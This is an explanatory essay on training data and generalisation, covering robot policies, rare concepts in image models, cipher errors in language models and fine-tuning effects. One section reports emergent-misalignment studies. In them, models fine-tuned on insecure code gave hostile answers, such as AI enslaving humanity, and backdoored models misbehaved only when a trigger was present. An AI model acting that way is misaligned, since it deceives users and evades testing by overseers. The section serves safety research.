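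The researchers tested these labels on laundry folding, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings, or all of them. With the labels, the model kept improving as they added worse recordings, whereas it could get worse without the labels. Labelling might therefore let developers keep varied data that a quality filter would discard.

Ai and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments in robotics that vary diversity while holding quantity fixed. They trained one model without the 20 per cent of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. They tested both on short tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data. The model trained without the most varied data did significantly worse on every task. This is strong evidence that the choice of data mattered more than the amount. It is weaker evidence that variety itself helped,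 because the most varied recordings may also have been the most similar to the test tasks.

The most impressive result was a transfer between robots. Ai and colleagues had recordings of small, light robots folding laundry but none of the larger UR5e robot doing so. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e with a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who had also never folded shirts with it. The model did more than copy the recorded movements. People steering the small robots often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth vertically, which suits the UR5e's longer arms.

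Success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The robot could do longer new jobs, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, only if a person talked it through them step by step. Developers could then train the model on those instructions so that the robot could do the job alone.

It is also hard to be sure that any of these tasks was new, because similar kitchen appliances appeared in the human video and in other laboratories' data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be in the training data under another label, or as incidental parts of other tasks, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" them. The same doubt applies to language models trained on the web. But remixing is still useful if it saves the developer from recording every new task.

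### Outside tests and the need for task data

Physical Intelligence ran the tests described above on its own models, π0.5 and π0.7, mostly with small numbers of trials. In the π0.5 ablations, each model had 10 trials on each of four tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such tests. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and compared pairs of models without knowing which was which. They ran 612 comparisons, with 4,284 trials in total. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per model did not rank the seven models reliably. This result is a better reason to doubt claims about general ability than to dismiss the ablations, because a narrow test can still detect a large effect on the tasks it contains.

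RoboArena is more independent than a company's own tests, but not fully independent, because some of its researchers also worked on Physical Intelligence's models. The study did not include π0.5 or π0.7. The best of the seven models tested was a version of the older π0, further trained on data from the type of robot used in the tests. Volunteers run the evaluations, and according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks models with few results.

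Older general models do badly on some outside tests. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, π0-FAST, another version of π0, succeeded in 98 of 420 trials in one group of tests and 14 of 220 in another. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings agree closely with RoboArena's. These scores show how far earlier models were from general competence, but they can't be used to predict how well π0.7 would do.

Hard tasks still seem to need data of their own. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. π0.7 later matched fine-tuned specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and other skilled work without being fine-tuned for each task. But its training data already included those tasks, and some of the recordings came from specialists that had improved through reinforcement learning. π0.7 did significantly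 worse when Ai and colleagues left out the recordings from earlier models' trials. Its success doesn't show that specialist training was unnecessary, because it learned from the results of that training. Physical Intelligence opened a service to outside developers in October 2026 that still lets them upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their own robots.

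## Where broad pretraining stops helping in a particular use

Developers who fine-tune a broad model for one job, as Physical Intelligence's customers do, expect its earlier training to supply most of what the job requires. That training can fall short when the job involves things that were rare even in an enormous training set. Fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned before, or change its behaviour on questions unrelated to the job.

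### Rare things in a large collection

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how an image model's performance on a concept depends on how common that concept is in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests. Most were objects, such as "goldfish", but some were scenes or activities. They counted how often each concept appeared in five sets of captioned images, the largest of which had about 400 million. Captions often mention things that the picture doesn't show, so they counted an image only if its caption and an image-tagging program both named the concept. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

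In every comparison, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time a concept became ten times as common:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here *f* is the number of training images that contain the concept, *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in *f*, and *a* is a constant. A concept a thousand times rarer scores 3*b* lower, because the logarithm of 1,000 is 3.

Suppose *b* is 10 points (an invented figure, since the slope varies between models and tests). A model that recognises an animal with a million training images 80 per cent of the time will then recognise an animal with a thousand images 50 per cent of the time. The table shows what the formula predicts if the developer collects more data.

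| | Common animal | Rare animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 80% | 50% |
| Twice as much of everything | 83% | 53% |
| 10,000 more images of each animal | 80.04% | 60.4% |

Doubling the whole collection leaves the gap unchanged, while adding 10,000 images of each animal closes about a third of it. So a developer with one task gets far more from images of the rare things in that task than from a larger sample of the web. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. It also comes from comparing different concepts, so adding images of one concept might not have exactly this effect.

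Crawling a different part of the web may not help much either. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 across four of the collections, although the collections differed greatly in size and in how their creators chose the images. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from each of the four relative to its size, so a model trained on everything on the web would still learn very little about them.

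A common concept is also likely to have more training images that closely resemble the test images, which might explain the pattern. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and used a model trained on the rest. Its scores were substantially lower, but they still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The pattern also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images. The researchers concluded that much of what people call zero-shot ability in these models comes from having seen the test concepts in training. This counts against the new-task claim, at least for image models, and is consistent with CLIP's poor results on handwritten digits.

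The same team then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but the gap narrowed among larger models as they improved, since each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag! Accuracy on individual concepts can be far below the average. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision Language Models*, report that CLIP models with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet scored below 10 per cent on more than ten concepts, such as the night snake.

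### Giving rare images a larger share

More recent work on Let It Wag! changes how often a model sees rare things and keeps the amount of training fixed. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted a large web collection into clusters of similar images. Some clusters held more than a million images and others fewer than a thousand. The researchers then chose the number of training images from each cluster by the rule

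$$S_i \propto c_i^{\alpha}$$

where *c*ᵢ is the size of cluster *i* and *S*ᵢ is the number of images it supplies. When α is 1, each cluster keeps its natural share. When α is 0, all clusters supply the same number. At α = 0.2, a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplies only about four times as many images. The table gives accuracy after short training runs of 106 million images.

| α | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
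|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal shares) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 (natural shares) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 (large clusters favoured) | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Moving from natural shares to α = 0.2 improved accuracy on rare concepts by half and on ordinary ones by a sixth. In a longer run of 640 million images, a model trained on a fixed random half of the data scored 35.5 per cent on Let It Wag! and 64.5 per cent on ImageNet. With α = 0.2 and a fresh draw from each cluster on every pass, the scores were 46.5 and 69.2 per cent. Most of the gain on rare concepts came from the change in shares rather than the fresh draws.

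This is better evidence about frequency than comparing concepts, because the test stays the same and only the shares of the training data change. It is also good evidence for variety over quantity, because the model benefited even though small clusters had to supply the same images repeatedly. Rebalancing reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since the best model was still 23 points worse on rare concepts than on ImageNet.

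Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, got smaller gains from a similar idea. They tagged 128 million images with the concepts in them and gave each training batch a more even mix of concepts. In four comparisons, this raised scores on Let It Wag! by 1.0 to 2.4 points. One CLIP model improved from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent. A simpler method, limiting the number of images of each common concept before training, raised that score only to 5.3. All these scores are low because the training runs were short.

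Frequency also predicts the performance of at least one much larger model. *GuessBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could guess what constructions in the game Minecraft represent. When the researchers grouped the answers by how common the words are in Dolma, an open text corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, average accuracy correlated with frequency at 0.85 or 0.77, depending on how they formed the groups. Averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger, and Dolma is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's unpublished training data. Rare words may also name things that are harder to build out of blocks. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so we can't infer from this result how large the effect is now.

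According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), language models often answer questions about rare subjects with fluent but false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. A lawyer who asks about an obscure statute may get a false answer that reads just like a correct one about a well-known statute.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that language models can do much worse on rare inputs than on common ones, even when the same fixed procedure works equally well on both. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 did far better with the shift of 13, although the two are equally hard to decode.

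With a shift of 12, which is also rare, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It showed the same weakness in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

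McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied the text. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in four of the comparisons.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
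|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% | 23% |

They explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output is in effect looking for the output that maximises

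$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a possible answer accounts for the encoded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But if it has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor might be 0.6 for the right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the wrong answer is also ten times more probable than the right one as ordinary text, the product of its two factors is five times as large, and the model outputs it. This is why GPT-4's mistakes were often sensible sentences that bore little relation to the message.

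GPT-4's broad training gave it some ability with ciphers, but also a strong tendency to produce the sort of text it had seen most. McCoy and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts. They noted that asking for step-by-step work could raise accuracy substantially, and did not argue that such tasks were impossible for language models.

### How newer models do with ciphers

A year later, the same researchers repeated some of these tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned through RL to work through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy at decoding a shift cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. But it now did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It scored 100 per cent at making acronyms from the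 first letters of words and 99.9 per cent at making them from the second letters, a much less common request.

The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks came back on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

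The number of tokens is only a rough measure of difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of leading open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answers. The accuracy results are more convincing and suggest that reasoning training helped more with rare tasks than with improbable answers.

Studies of other models from 2025 and early 2026 found similar weaknesses. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 on a range of ciphers. No model did well on all of them, and mistakes with names were common. A name is hard to guess from the rest of a sentence, so a model that relies on probable text is likely to struggle with it. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 predicted the results of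 short programs that compare two numbers. When the programs were written in an unconventional form, GPT-5 needed more tokens and was less accurate, and raising the token limit did not solve the problem.

By the autumn of 2026, the best models could break ciphers that had defeated people for generations. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took six hours to solve an 1809 coded letter written on Napoleon's orders. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a harder case, in which a user asked the model to try any of the unbroken messages on a website about the Enigma, Germany's cipher machine in the Second World War. GPT-6 Astra picked a promising one and guessed that it contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. It then found the key and the message by writing software to simulate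 the machine and search for settings that fit.

A program that simulates a cipher machine works equally well on probable and improbable text, so a model that writes one avoids the weakness McCoy and colleagues found. They suggested in 2024 that running code might solve the problem. Probability still helped GPT-6 Astra guess a likely phrase, as human codebreakers did with Enigma, but it helped with the search and did not distort the answer. Neither success repeats the original comparison between probable and improbable answers, so they don't show that the effect has gone when a model answers directly. This hardly matters to someone who needs a message decoded, as long as the model can run code.

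Researchers disagree about what the newer models have learned. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably rely on "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. If he is right, rare material should remain harder for these models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in the same article that one well-known set of failures came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete, and every researcher interviewed accepted that negative results may not apply to the newest models. The GPT-4 results should therefore be read as findings about an older model, but they are still a good guide to where to look for mistakes, which is in answers that would be unusual in web text.

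### How fine-tuning distorts features

If a broad model has had too little training on a task, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune it on examples of that task. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make the model worse at cases just outside that set. For instance, CLIP lost most of its extra robustness when it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) identified one reason in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

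The researchers compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model. *Full fine-tuning* adjusts every parameter. *Linear probing* keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, which turns those features into an answer. They tested both methods on new images similar to the training examples and on images from a different source. In one case, they trained a model to classify satellite photographs of North America and tested it on photographs of Africa and Europe.

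| Method | In-distribution accuracy (6 datasets) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than the other way of adapting the model on familiar images, but 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Because this compares two adaptation methods, it doesn't measure how much the model forgot. But a developer who tested only on familiar images would usually have picked full fine-tuning, which did worse on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets.

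Suppose each input consists of two numbers, *p* and *q*, and the right answer is 2(*p* + *q*). Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, *p* + *q*, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. Suppose also that *q* is zero in every fine-tuning example. Linear probing learns to multiply by 2 and gets every input right, including those where *q* is not zero.

Full fine-tuning changes the feature and the last layer together. If the multiplier starts at zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the feature becomes 1.6*p* + *q* and the multiplier reaches only 1.25, so the model answers 2*p* + 1.25*q*. This fits the training examples perfectly, but when *p* and *q* are both 1, the model answers 3.25 instead of 4. The weight on *q* inside the feature never changed because *q* was always zero in training and so had no effect on the training error. Kumar and colleagues call this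 *feature distortion*. Training changes the features in the directions that the examples cover, leaves them unchanged in other directions, and fits the last layer to the changed features.

The developer can avoid this by training the last layer first. The multiplier is then already 2 and the error already zero when full fine-tuning begins, so nothing else has to change. Real features are never perfect, so some adjustment is still needed, but this two-stage method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten out-of-distribution tests, using about as much computing power.

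Further checks support the explanation. Stopping full fine-tuning at the best moment for unfamiliar images raised its average only to 61.3 per cent, so the problem wasn't simply too much training. On one set of animal photographs, the two-stage method changed the features about 20 times less than full fine-tuning. The most direct check gave weaker support, because full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images only about 13 per cent more than those of unfamiliar ones.

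Full fine-tuning isn't always worse than linear probing. It did better on ImageNetV2 and another test set that closely copied the original data, and the theory predicts that it will do worse only when the pretrained features are good and the new cases are quite different. The theory covers a very simple network, and all the experiments used image models that are now old. The theory also assumes that pretraining has already covered both the familiar and the unfamiliar cases well. Feature distortion can therefore lose a developer part of what broad pretraining supplied, but it isn't an argument against broad pretraining.

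### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a language model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026; first reported in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, *人工知能* (2026).

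The model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment* and found it in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

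Control experiments show that narrow examples were not enough to cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code, an equally narrow subject, did not produce it. *Emergent Misalignment*, the first report of the work, reports that insecure code did not produce it either if the user in each example asked for such code for a computer security class. The code was still flawed, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. The model seems to have learned something general from what the examples implied about the assistant's conduct.

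*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a partial explanation. A model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but misbehaving everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. This resembles the trade-off in small transformers, which can learn a general method because it is simpler than a long list of special cases, except that here the simpler solution is unwanted. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict them, so developers can't rely on intuition to tell which narrow datasets are safe.

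Broad pretraining may even make the problem possible. The web contains many stories about evil computers, and fine-tuning could be strengthening a pattern the model learned from them, though this is only a guess. According to an English summary from Nature Asia, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

The security-class result suggests making the legitimate purpose of any harmful-looking examples explicit, but this works only if the developer notices that the examples look harmful. Developers often mix general text into the specialist data to limit forgetting, as they did for BloombergGPT and Lang1, but the results from those models give no evidence that this would have prevented emergent misalignment.

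Testing the finished model on questions outside its job is sensible, but it can miss the problem. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. These models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so anyone testing them without it would have seen nothing wrong.

### Failures that more training data would not fix

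A general model can pass a medical exam and still fail in a clinic for reasons unrelated to its training data. Suppose it recommends an unsuitable drug. The drug may have been rare in the training data, in which case more text about it, or a reference work supplied with the question, should help. Or the model may have learned plenty about the drug but never received the patient's allergy record, which no web corpus could contain, however broad. Or the doctor may have mentioned only half the symptoms, or asked for a quick answer when the model needed to work through the case.

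A hospital can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It can give the model the missing record and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, an experienced user can ask the same question in full. An error that remains after both changes is more likely to come from training.

Many of the medical models' apparent gaps in knowledge, for example, were failures to answer in the required form. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 seemed much better at reversing sentences in its chat window than through the interface programmers use, although they didn't test this systematically. By contrast, BloombergGPT's lead on company filings probably came from its training data.

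Test scores can hide all three causes. Specialists write exam questions clearly and normally include every fact needed to answer them. If developers also choose RL tasks with public tests in mind, as Sutskever suspects, models will have had an unusual amount of practice at such questions. A hospital would learn more from a trial on its own recent cases, with its own staff asking the questions and giving the model only the information available at the time.
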